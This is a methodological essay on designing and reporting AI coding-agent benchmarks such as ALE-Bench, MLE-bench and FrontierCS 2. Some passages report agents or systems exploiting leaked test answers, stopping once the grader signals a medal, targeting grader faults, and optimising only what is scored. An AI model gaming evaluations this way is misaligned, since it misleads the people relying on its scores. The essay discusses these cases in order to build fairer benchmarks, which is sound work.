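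| Aim | Tools | Budget | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code unaided | None | One answer, with a token limit | A minimal one, the same for every model |
| Using a fixed set of tools | The same tools and instructions for every model | Equal time, tokens and calls | One fixed version for every model |
| The best result of any system | Anything the rules don't forbid | A generous limit, or none | The entrant's own |

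ALE-Bench's one-shot setting comes close to measuring unaided coding, but it lets a model use error messages to repair a failed program. Grading only the first program would be stricter, but an otherwise good answer would then fail because of a single undeclared variable. UK AISI's *Frontier-CS*, the British government's AI Security Institute's version of an earlier benchmark, has an "agentic" setting that users can switch off, so they can run the same 238 problems with or without it.

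*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAE-Bench, a benchmark for studying how models use a fixed set of tools. It tests 27 models on 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code, such as checking an expense claim against a receipt and a reimbursement rule. Many of the tasks aren't programming problems, but the design would also work for a coding benchmark. Every model runs in the same version of OpenCode, a coding agent, with OpenCode's own tools disabled. The model can use only the benchmark's 27 tools, which do jobs such as reading files, cropping images and doing calculations. Every model gets the same instructions, starting files and budget for a given task.

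Disabling the agent's built-in tools matters because an agent with a command line can write its own replacement for a missing tool, such as the input generator for ahc006, the food-delivery problem. If the agent can do this, removing the tool shows only how much time a ready-made version saves.

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the best result of a whole system. Mang and colleagues made 47 of its 48 tasks by taking code that researchers had published with a paper and deleting the part that implemented the paper's main contribution. The agent has to write a replacement that beats the deleted code. Each of the 12 models ran in one harness, nearly always its maker's own, and Mang and colleagues say that the harness is part of what they measure. Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, passed 58% of the tasks. By December the leaderboard covered 20 models, and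 Opus 5.5 still led with 28 passes, followed by two Gemini 4 models with 26 each (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*).

The older *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) also lets entrants bring their own harness. It uses 75 past contests from the data-science site Kaggle. The agent gets the training data, usually trains a model on it, and submits a file of predictions for test data whose answers it has not seen. Predictions earn a bronze, silver or gold medal if they would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

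| Benchmark | What the agent can do before grading | Limits | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Run programs, generate inputs, draw outputs, see public scores | Length of the original contest | The entrant's own |
| MLE-bench | Train and test models, check the format of a submission | 24 hours by default | The entrant's own |
| TAE-Bench | Use the 27 supplied tools | The same budget for every model | One fixed version |
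| FrontierCS 2 | Run the code, get development scores for 3 to 100 versions | Five hours | One per model, mostly its maker's |

### One standard harness or the entrant's own

Liu and colleagues gave every model the same harness, but it may suit some models better than others. They write that the harness introduces no differences in capability, and that any differences in behaviour therefore come from the models. However, a model that its developer trained with one set of tools may do worse with unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues also found that models from the same company tend to use similar combinations of tools, so a different set of 27 tools might have changed the ranking.

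MLE-bench's first results show that a standard harness can badly understate a model's ability. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of contests in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle problems, 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although the prompt told the agent to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out. If Chan and colleagues had made MLAB compulsory, GPT-4o's medal rate would have been less than a tenth of its rate in AIDE.

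Letting entrants use their own harnesses avoids this problem, but makes it impossible to tell whether a new record comes from a better model or better software around it. Running each model in both a standard harness and its maker's own would separate the two effects, but roughly double the cost. A cheaper compromise is to keep separate tables for models in the standard harness and for complete systems.

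### Supplying or withholding the generator and the scorer

A benchmark that supplies both tools lets an agent spend its time on the algorithm. Without them, the score also reflects whether the agent can read the rules closely and build its own tests. That skill is useful, but hard to isolate from the final score. An agent that misreads the rules of ahc006 may write both a bad generator and a bad program, and the score won't show which one lowered it. It would be clearer to grade generator-writing as a separate task.

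A benchmark can also give the agent a program that produces the right output for any input. In MirrorCode, which Import AI (2026) describes, an agent has to rebuild an existing program. It can run the original from the command line, but has no access to the source code or the web. The agent doesn't have to work out the right outputs itself, but it must decide which inputs to try. This method works only where a correct program already exists, so it couldn't provide the best route on an ahc006 map.

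MLE-bench provides a validation server that checks whether a submission has the right format but returns no score on the test data, whereas Kaggle often lets people see the public score of up to five submissions a day. An agent therefore has to set aside some of its training data to estimate how well it is doing. This means the benchmark also tests how well the agent judges its own work, but it makes the comparison with people less even.

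Agents did not always use even the format check. GPT-4o made a submission in 70.7% of its AIDE runs, but a valid one in only 54.9%, although it could use the check without penalty and the prompt encouraged it to. The harness could have run the check on every submission and returned any errors, so that a good model did not fail because of a missing column. A designer who wants to measure whether agents check their own work should leave the check optional and report invalid submissions separately from weak ones.

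### How much a test run should return

More detailed feedback helps an agent find faults, but it also fills the model's context. An ahc006 map contains 4,000 coordinates, so returning the inputs for all 50 public maps would add 200,000 numbers to the context, not counting the routes. A total score alone leaves out too much, including the slow runs that later cause timeouts. A sensible default is to return a short summary with the verdict, the score on each case, and the longest running time, and to save the inputs and outputs in files that the agent can open when needed.

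The same approach works for pictures. The harness can offer a drawing of any one map on request, with a short text summary, such as a list of the orders that add most to the route. Sending both after every test run would use more tokens and might distract the model.

In FrontierCS 2, a separate program called the judge scores the agent's work. The agent can submit a patch (a set of code changes) at any time during its five hours. The judge returns the patch's score on a set of development workloads and the number of workloads that met the target for each measure. It doesn't return the score of the original researchers' code or the scoring program's detailed output. On a task about speeding up a video generator, for example, the agent might learn that every clip was fast enough but two fell short on image quality. It would then know to work on image quality, but not how far the two clips were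 from the target.

The agent can run much more than this by itself. It has a working copy of the repository in a sandbox with one to eight processor cores, and on most tasks that need a graphics processor (GPU) it can start one for its own experiments. The total GPU time allowed for these experiments ranges from 15 minutes to 15 hours. Only the judge can use the GPUs that produce the official measurements.

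### Limits on calls, time and money

FrontierCS 2 allows 100 scored patches on 25 of its tasks and only three on seven others, most of which involve training or running large models. An agent with 100 attempts can tune a setting by trial and error, while one with three has to do most of its testing itself and save the official runs for changes it already expects to work. Averaging scores across both kinds of task gives a reasonable picture of research work, but doesn't show which of these skills an agent lacks.

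Bespoke Labs instead sets no limit on submissions during its 24-hour runs. After each submission, the agent gets a validation score and the time remaining, but never a score on the hidden test data. This works well when scoring takes little compute, because it shows whether an agent keeps improving or starts overfitting to the validation data.

A time limit also affects the result. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of MLE-bench contests with a 24-hour limit and 11.8% with a 100-hour limit. A limit in hours favours models that respond quickly, while a limit in tokens does not account for speed. A limit in dollars is closest to what a buyer cares about, but the same run may cost half as much a year later.

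The size of the spending limit can decide which model ranks first. Mang and colleagues recalculated their results for a range of budgets, treating any run that cost more than the budget as having no submission. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because they could only put a lower bound on its costs. The method may also underrate expensive models, since an agent informed of a $5 limit might have submitted a simpler patch before reaching it. The harness should therefore show the agent its limits at the start and report what remains.

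Extra computing power helps only if the agent uses it. In 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of MLE-bench contests with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences well within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several of the logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Newer models may well make better use of extra hardware, so benchmark designers should still control it.

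The budget for repeated runs limits every design choice. Faisal estimates that a full evaluation of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCS 2 costs about $1,000 in model fees and $400 in computing. Testing one tool with one model, using three full evaluations with the tool and three without, would therefore cost about $8,400.

### Public cases and hidden cases

The number of public cases matters less if agents have an input generator, because agents can make more cases themselves. Without one, a designer has to weigh the reliability of the public score against the time each evaluation takes. On ahc006, running 50 maps takes about ten seconds, so there is little reason to supply only five. On a FrontierCS 2 task where one evaluation takes hours on several GPUs, only a small development set may be practical.

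The designer also has to decide whether the hidden cases should follow the same rules as the public ones. For ahc006, the organisers could use hidden maps that place all the restaurants in four towns instead of spreading them evenly over the square. A program that relies on finding about 58 compact orders near the office would then do badly, and one that analyses each map before choosing orders would do better. But the problem statement says the locations are evenly spread, so an agent would lose points for relying on it. A fair version would warn the agent that the final maps may differ, but its results would no longer be comparable with those of people, who solved the original problem.

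Most hidden cases in FrontierCS 2 differ only slightly from the development cases, with new random seeds, queries or input graphs, but some differ more. On one task, the agent designs a circuit that decides which data packet a network switch should send next, and the hidden cases include a larger circuit than any in development. Several agents moved a set of counters from memory into faster registers, but some of those designs were slower than the original researchers' design on the largest circuit. Three of the 12 agents passed. A change in size like this is fair because anyone designing such a circuit would expect it to grow.

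Hidden cases can also become less useful as entrants learn from the scores which programs do well on them. *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes how the organisers of a contest on the site AIcrowd address this. They score every entry on 50 public and 50 private neural networks, to check whether public scores are better than private ones. At the end of a phase, each team picks up to two entries, and the organisers rerun them on new networks generated from unused random seeds. ALE-Bench couldn't copy this exactly, because its performance scale depends on how people did on the original cases.

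### How feedback can contaminate the final score

The simplest form of contamination is grading on the public cases. On ahc006, that would reward an agent for storing good routes for 50 particular maps. Grading on public cases does no harm if solving them is the whole task. In the one FrontierCS 2 task that didn't come from a paper's code, the agent has to break 200 published encryption puzzles. That task has no hidden cases, because a correct secret solves the puzzle however the agent found it.

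A harness can also leak information about the hidden test data without showing the agent any answers. *KAPSO*, for example, ended its MLE-bench runs as soon as the official grader awarded a medal. This yes-or-no signal lets the system stop changing an entry once it wins. Chan and colleagues' results indicate how much repeated chances can help. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt, and in 34.1% when any of eight attempts could count.

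OpenAI has since added safeguards against such leaks. A version of its *MLE-bench* project page whose newest result dates from February 2026 has a "Known Leakage" column, which marks systems whose developers say that they used leaked test answers. The highest entry, Disarray, is marked and won medals in 77.8% of contests, while the best unmarked entries won medals in 61.3%. OpenAI later moved the marked entries to a separate table. Because the column depends on developers' own statements, an unmarked entry may still have used leaked answers. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, submitted in May, warlockee (2026) declares that the harness gave the agent no signals derived from the hidden test data.

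Some leaks come from the tasks themselves. OpenAI lists four MLE-bench contests in which the supplied files give away test answers. These leaks could add at most four medals in 75, or 5.3 percentage points, to an agent's result. OpenAI has put off repairing them because that would make new results incomparable with old ones, and it plans to fix them together in a second version. Until then, an agent that notices a leak can beat one that solves the problem as intended. If a benchmark numbered its versions from the start and reran a few leading systems after each repair, it could fix faults and still relate new results to old ones.

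**Answers on the web.** Many Kaggle contests have published solutions. MLE-bench forbids agents to look at them and supplies a program that uses GPT-4o to search the agent's logs for rule-breaking. Another program compares the agent's code with the contest's 50 leading public notebooks, and an entry that is more than 60% similar to any of them is disqualified. These checks can miss a solution that the agent has rewritten, and may flag ordinary code that many people write the same way. FrontierCS 2 instead cuts off the agent's internet access, except for calls to its own model. This prevents the agent from downloading the original researchers' code, but also from looking up documentation. Under either approach, the model can still use what it remembers from training.

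ALE-Bench includes the scorer's source code. Human contestants get most of the same information from the visualiser, so Imajuku and colleagues consider the effect on fairness minimal. Seeing the code clarifies what counts as a valid answer, but it may also reveal a fault in the grader that a program could use to score well without solving the problem. The risk is greatest when the agent can read or change the files that decide its grade, so FrontierCS 2 and Bespoke Labs keep grading in a separate container. For problems like ahc006, a good compromise is to publish the scoring rule, keep the hidden cases secret, and run the official scorer where the agent can't reach it.

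When a benchmark scores speed, the hardware also affects the result. In FrontierCS 2, the judge times the agent's patch against the original researchers' code on GPUs that the agent can't access. On the video task, the new code must take no more than 96% of the original's time. This margin keeps small timing fluctuations from making an equally fast program pass as faster, but it also rejects a real improvement of 3%.

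**Programs fitted to the checks.** An agent may improve only what the grader measures, without breaking any rule. On the packet-switching task, Claude Opus 5.5's circuit got the highest score because it was the fastest. It was also the largest circuit that passed, but size did not affect the score. Gemini 4 Argon's design also beat the original and was about the same size as it. Mang and colleagues think that benchmarks like theirs should report unscored resource use, such as circuit size, next to the result. On a task about private database lookups, one passing design cut the data sent far more than any other, but they noticed this only by reading the patches because it was not apparent from the pass or the score. Bespoke Labs uses an AI agent to check tasks before use, and finished runs, for ways around the intended task.

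### ALE-Bench's rules

Imajuku and colleagues place almost no restrictions on how an agent develops its program, but they are stricter about the final scoring. The scoring must run on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8375C, the processor type AtCoder's own judging system uses, or on one that performs equally well. Entrants who use other hardware may publish their results but must describe the machine. They count whichever is larger, processor time or elapsed time, so a program gains nothing by splitting its work over several cores.

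Fixing the processor is a good rule, since an annealing program can try more changes in two seconds on a faster one. Modest differences in speed seem to matter little. When Imajuku and colleagues reran some programs from older contests on the newer, slightly faster system, scores and ranks hardly changed. But the rule covers only the final scoring. If a program with a fixed number of steps takes 1.9 seconds when an agent tests it on a fast machine, it would take 2.09 seconds on a processor where everything takes 10% longer, and its total on ahc006 would be zero. Test runs should use the same processor as the final scoring, and the harness shouldn't run more programs at once than the machine has cores. Imajuku and colleagues did this in their own experiments, running at most 52 programs at a time on 64 cores.

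Allowing unlimited computing during development suits a contest between complete systems and needs no enforcement. But teams can raise their scores by paying for more drafts and test runs. A second table with a fixed budget per problem would let smaller teams compete and make methods easier to compare.

The rules on web searches are weaker. An agent may look up programming methods and libraries, but may not open pages that contain terms such as "AtCoder", "AHC" or the name of the problem. A harness can enforce this with a keyword filter, but the filter would miss a blog post that explains a winning method without using any of those terms. It would also block harmless pages, including the documentation for AtCoder's own programming library, which the agent's programs may use. An offline copy of the permitted documentation would work better.

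Agents may use public libraries, but not another entrant's complete contest submission. This rule is sensible, but it leaves many cases between copying a program and borrowing its main idea unclear. Human contestants also learn from past winners, but they do so before seeing the new problem.

The clearest rule bans human help during a run, except to restart the agent after a technical failure such as a hardware crash or a lost connection. A restart can give the agent a fresh attempt after a bad beginning, so entrants should log each one, with the reason for it and any work the agent carried over.

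These rules were not designed to measure what a single tool adds, so a researcher testing the visualiser on ALE-Bench would have to add the controls required for such a measurement. The researcher would also have to extend the search ban to ready-made visualisers, because an agent without the official one could otherwise find a substitute online.

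## Reporting results so that they can be compared

Readers can use a well-controlled experiment only if they know what the controls were. Suppose two teams publish average performances of 1,500 and 1,600 on ALE-Bench, but the first team's agent wrote 20 programs per problem and the second team's wrote 2,000. The 100-point gap may have nothing to do with their tools.

### The minimum report

| What to report | Why readers need it |
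|---|---|
| Tools offered, including any command line or web access | An agent with a command line can build a substitute for a missing tool |
| How often the agent used each tool, and in what share of runs | An agent may ignore a tool |
| What each tool returned to the model | A harness may record running times or draw pictures without passing them on |
| Prompt wording about testing and stopping | Advice to keep testing can raise a score without any new tool |
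| Model version and settings, harness and release | Either can change while the name stays the same |
| Budget and actual spending | Agents often stop long before the limit |
| Number of programs written | Picking the best of many raises a score by itself |
| Rule for choosing the final program | The last version may be much worse than the best one |
| Hardware for test runs and final scoring | A program tuned on a fast machine may time out on a slower one |
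| Number of runs and the uncertainty | A small gain may be luck |
| Benchmark version, problems used and share of runs with a valid grade | A missing grade can look like a failure |

Reports of tool use should include more than an average. An agent that makes 100 test runs on one problem and none on the other 39 averages 2.5 per problem, which doesn't describe its behaviour on any of them. Reports should also separate test runs that the model requested from those the harness made automatically, because only the requested runs show that the model decided to test.

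Budgets need a rule for what happens when a run reaches a limit. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash on ALE-Bench's lite version with limits of $5, 200 steps and 12 hours per run. Cost was the main limit, and if a run reached another limit first, it received the score of its best program so far. The paper also reports that 48 runs with larger budgets ended early because of errors related to the model's context limit. Without that detail, readers might assume those runs used their whole budget.

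The record for each run can be short. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) records the benchmark version and problem set, the model and agent settings, what the agent could access, the budget, the retry rule and the computing environment. GPT-5.5 used a different agent tool from the other three models, so the paper treats each score as a result of the model and tool together.

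### Numbers that belong side by side

A test of the visualiser on ahc006, the food-delivery problem, might produce these invented results. The scores are points per map.

| | Without visualiser | With visualiser |
|---|---|---|
| First valid program, private score | 13,900 | 14,000 |
| Final program, public score | 19,600 | 20,100 |
| Final program, private score | 19,400 | 19,700 |
| Model cost | $7.00 | $8.40 |

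The tool gain is 300 points when measured by the final programs' private scores, but would have been 500 by their public scores. The first programs are a useful check, because an agent has no output to draw until it has written a program. A large gap between the two groups' first programs would suggest luck or some difference between the groups other than the tool.

The agent with the visualiser also spent 20% more, so the report needs a curve of score against cost. The researcher can save the best program so far when spending reaches $1, $2, $4 and so on, then score the saved programs on the hidden cases after the run. If the agent with the visualiser had a score of 19,500 after spending $7.00, the gain at equal cost would be only 100 points. ALE-Bench allows one private evaluation per problem, so the researcher would have to present the extra scores as a separate analysis and hide them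 from the agent.

Some leaderboards report several of these numbers together. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, the 17 September 2026 row for GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness lists a pass rate of 28.0% on 30 tasks, with an interval from 13.3% to 42.0%. A full run took 7.9 hours and cost $375.70. With an interval that wide, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

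Snorkel AI (2026) added three trials per model to its Senior SWE-Bench, along with curves of score against cost at different effort levels. It reports the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of the three trials (pass@3) and in all three (pass^3). If a model had an independent 50% chance on every task, these would be about 88% and 13%, so anyone reporting a score has to specify which one it is. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7% on a single trial. The cost curve may be more useful than the ranking for comparing tied models.

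### A filled-in example

The published figures for o4-mini-high, writing in C++, fill in most of the minimum report.

| Item | One-shot setting | Four-hour revision |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance, 40 problems | 841 | 1,520 |
| Model | o4-mini-2025-04-16, high reasoning effort | The same |
| Test runs | Automatic, on the public cases | The same |
| Feedback to the model | Errors only | Errors, verdicts and scores |
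| Visualiser | Not used | Not used |
| Limit per problem | Five attempts | Four hours |
| Model responses per problem | About 1.1 | About 150 |
| Model cost per problem | $0.041 | $7.174 |
| Final program | The first accepted one | The accepted one with the best public score |
| Processor | Intel Xeon Platinum 8375C | The same |
| Repeated runs | None reported | None reported |
| Uncertainty of the average | Not reported | Not reported |

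The response counts are estimates based on the costs per problem and per response that Imajuku and colleagues report. For the revision runs, the cost per response comes from the ten lite problems.

Revision cost about 175 times as much as the one-shot setting (7.174 / 0.041 ≈ 175), enough to pay for about 175 separate one-shot attempts at each problem.

The costs cover only model fees. Each machine ran up to four problems at once, so 40 four-hour sessions would occupy one machine for about 40 hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, that would add $200 to the $287 in model fees for the revision runs.

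The most important omission is repeated runs. Imajuku and colleagues argue that results on their benchmark vary little between runs, because random differences between single steps even out over a long run. That may be true of many problems, but a single timeout can reduce a total score to zero, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running all 40 problems ten times in the one-shot setting would have cost only about $16.

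The main results also omit the average public score of the final programs, so readers can't see how much of the improvement on the public cases carried over to the hidden ones.

### ALE-Bench standings and what they measure

The official leaderboard now uses different settings. The current version of Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026) is dated 21 March 2026 and replaced one from 17 June 2025. On their conference poster, Imajuku and colleagues plot each model's results at refinement budgets of x1 (no refinement), x2, x4, x8 and x16.

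For x1, Sakana AI drew 15 samples from the model and selected the one with the median score on 50 local cases. This gives a typical result, whereas choosing the best of 15 would favour lucky samples. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the median score of 15 samples varies only about a third as much as the score of a single sample.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its ALE-Bench results from this leaderboard. It says that models revise their programs "over a fixed time budget". This description fits the four-hour experiments of 2025 better than runs limited by the number of refinements, so anyone who quotes a score from Epoch AI's chart should check which kind of budget was used.

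A page by Stanford's AIMS Lab covers 102 models, some released after March 2026, at five refinement budgets, but it reports each result only as accepted or not accepted. On this measure o4-mini-high gets 98% and Claude Fable 5 gets 96%. These rates are almost no help in judging which model writes better programs, because even the simplest valid route on ahc006 is accepted.

For complete agent systems, published averages on the ten lite problems rose from 1,879.3 for ALE-Agent in 2025 to 1,909.4 for *KAPSO* in January 2026 and 2,478.6 for *Organon* in October 2026, but only some of these figures can be compared.

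| Comparison | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| Two models on the current leaderboard at the same refinement budget | Yes, if their reasoning settings are also comparable |
| Leaderboard x1 and the 2025 one-shot setting | No: one is a median of 15 samples, the other a single run with up to five attempts |
| Leaderboard x16 and the four-hour loop | No: o4-mini-high gave about 150 responses per problem in the loop |
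| Full version and lite version | No: the same o4-mini-high runs average 1,520 on one and 1,411 on the other |
| ALE-Agent and *KAPSO* | Yes, but the result is close to a tie |
| ALE-Agent and *Organon* | Only as complete systems |

*KAPSO* claims an improvement over ALE-Agent in both performance and cost, with a 30-point lead and a total cost of $914.80 against $1,003.30. It also warns that the results may be noisy because they cover so few contests. A 30-point lead on ten problems is too small to rank the two systems.

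The $5 runs with Gemini 3 Flash don't belong in this series because their 12-hour limit is three times what ALE-Bench's rules allow for most short contests. They can still be compared with other agents run under the same limits.

### What a success rate hides

Two agents can get the same result in very different ways, and a pass rate doesn't show the difference. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, that two agents fixed. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 took 10 steps and had no failed actions. OpenCode with GLM-5 took 49 steps, with repeated failures and recoveries. The agents differed in both model and harness, so the example doesn't show which caused the extra steps and failures.

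The TraceProbe software converts the logs of different harnesses into a common format. It sorts each step into one of nine types, such as reading a file, searching or running a command, and records the outcome. It then uses fixed rules to detect patterns such as repeated searches or a skipped check. A second module lines up two runs to find where they diverge.

Shu and colleagues applied TraceProbe to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified from five combinations of model and harness. Successful and failed runs often worked on the same files. They were easier to tell apart by which function the agent changed and how it finished the task. Repeated searching was the most consistent warning sign of failure, but it mainly indicated which tasks were hard and can't explain why a particular run failed. Even successful runs differed in how quickly they reached the relevant code and how much failed work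 they did.

These measures could show where a tool helps. A visualiser might leave the pass rate unchanged but halve the number of failed edits, which would still save money. However, TraceProbe would need changes to measure this on ALE-Bench. It labels a file change as reverted if the agent later overwrites the same file, so if an agent wrote 100 versions of one program, TraceProbe would label 99 of them as reverted. On SWE-bench, it uses the official fix to decide which files are relevant, so an agent that found a different valid fix might appear to have looked in the wrong files.

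### Shared standards and their errors

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) introduced a shared harness to make agent results easier to compare. They tested it in 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and released all the logs. In most of their comparisons, more reasoning effort lowered accuracy, which is a good reason to report that setting.

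Standard software can also contain errors that affect many results at once. Yangze Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated some of the leaderboard's results from its published files. On a benchmark in which agents change airline bookings, a general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points below an agent built for the benchmark. But the grader had evaluated only 51% of the general-purpose agent's conversations, compared with 98% of the other agent's.

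The grader ran only after a conversation had formally ended, but the general agent often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation. The leaderboard recorded these conversations as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

Most of that rise came from tasks where the correct outcome was an unchanged database, so an agent could pass without accomplishing much. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Even so, readers would have had some warning about the original comparison if a column had shown the share of runs that were graded.

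Liu found other errors that affect items in the minimum report:

- **Cost.** The leaderboard counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported token use in 70 of 134 runs. One run appeared to cost $149.98 when the true figure was $74.99.
- **Tool use.** In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the agent's list of actions included actions by the grader. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls at all, but the record contained the complete correct sequence.
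- **Grader version.** On a related benchmark, τ²-bench, an announced correction to the grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In a separate case, rescoring four old files with newer software lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points, because the software set up the wrong test environment.

The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the grading, cost and tool-use errors within five weeks and added warnings. As of 3 November 2026, they had not changed the archived numbers.

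Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that were graded and the grader's version, recording who performed each action, and checking costs for double counting. According to Liu, *Rollout Cards* by Masters and colleagues (2026) asks researchers to declare failed and skipped runs, after an audit found that none of 50 code repositories did so. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues (2025) covers the design of tasks and scoring rules, so a benchmark could pass it and still have every error that Liu found.

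### Cost and trade secrets

Full reporting can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) estimates a median of roughly $800 in model fees to test one agent on the paper's selection of benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Running each benchmark three times would cost about $2,400. Requiring three runs could exclude small teams or push researchers towards cheaper models.

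But repeated runs are the only expensive item on the list. A harness already has the tool calls, settings and spending, and can save them automatically. When repeats are too expensive, researchers can still report the single run and avoid drawing fine distinctions from it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times per task and reported the median run. It ran four others, including GPT-6 Astra, only once because of cost. Results varied too much for one run to rank agents that were a few points apart, so the paper's main comparison uses a later version of the benchmark. It doesn't compare scores between the two versions, because some harnesses and reasoning settings changed along with the tasks.

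The other objection is that prompts and logs could help rivals copy a commercial agent, and exact spending could reveal private discounts. The concern is reasonable, but most of the minimum report consists of counts, limits and version numbers, and developers can calculate costs from public list prices, as *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* does. Some companies publish much more than the minimum. Sakana AI, for example, released the logs and total cost of ALE-Agent's winning run in contest 058, though other companies might lose an advantage by doing the same.

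Solutions in published logs can end up in the training data of later models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its logs and publishes a script to decrypt them, which should keep most web scrapers from collecting the plain text while still letting researchers check the results.

A table of complete systems can include a score even if the developer keeps its prompts secret. But readers can't use that score to estimate how much a tool improved performance, because they can't tell whether the prompts changed along with the tool. The table should mark the prompts as undisclosed rather than leave a blank, which readers could mistake for "none".
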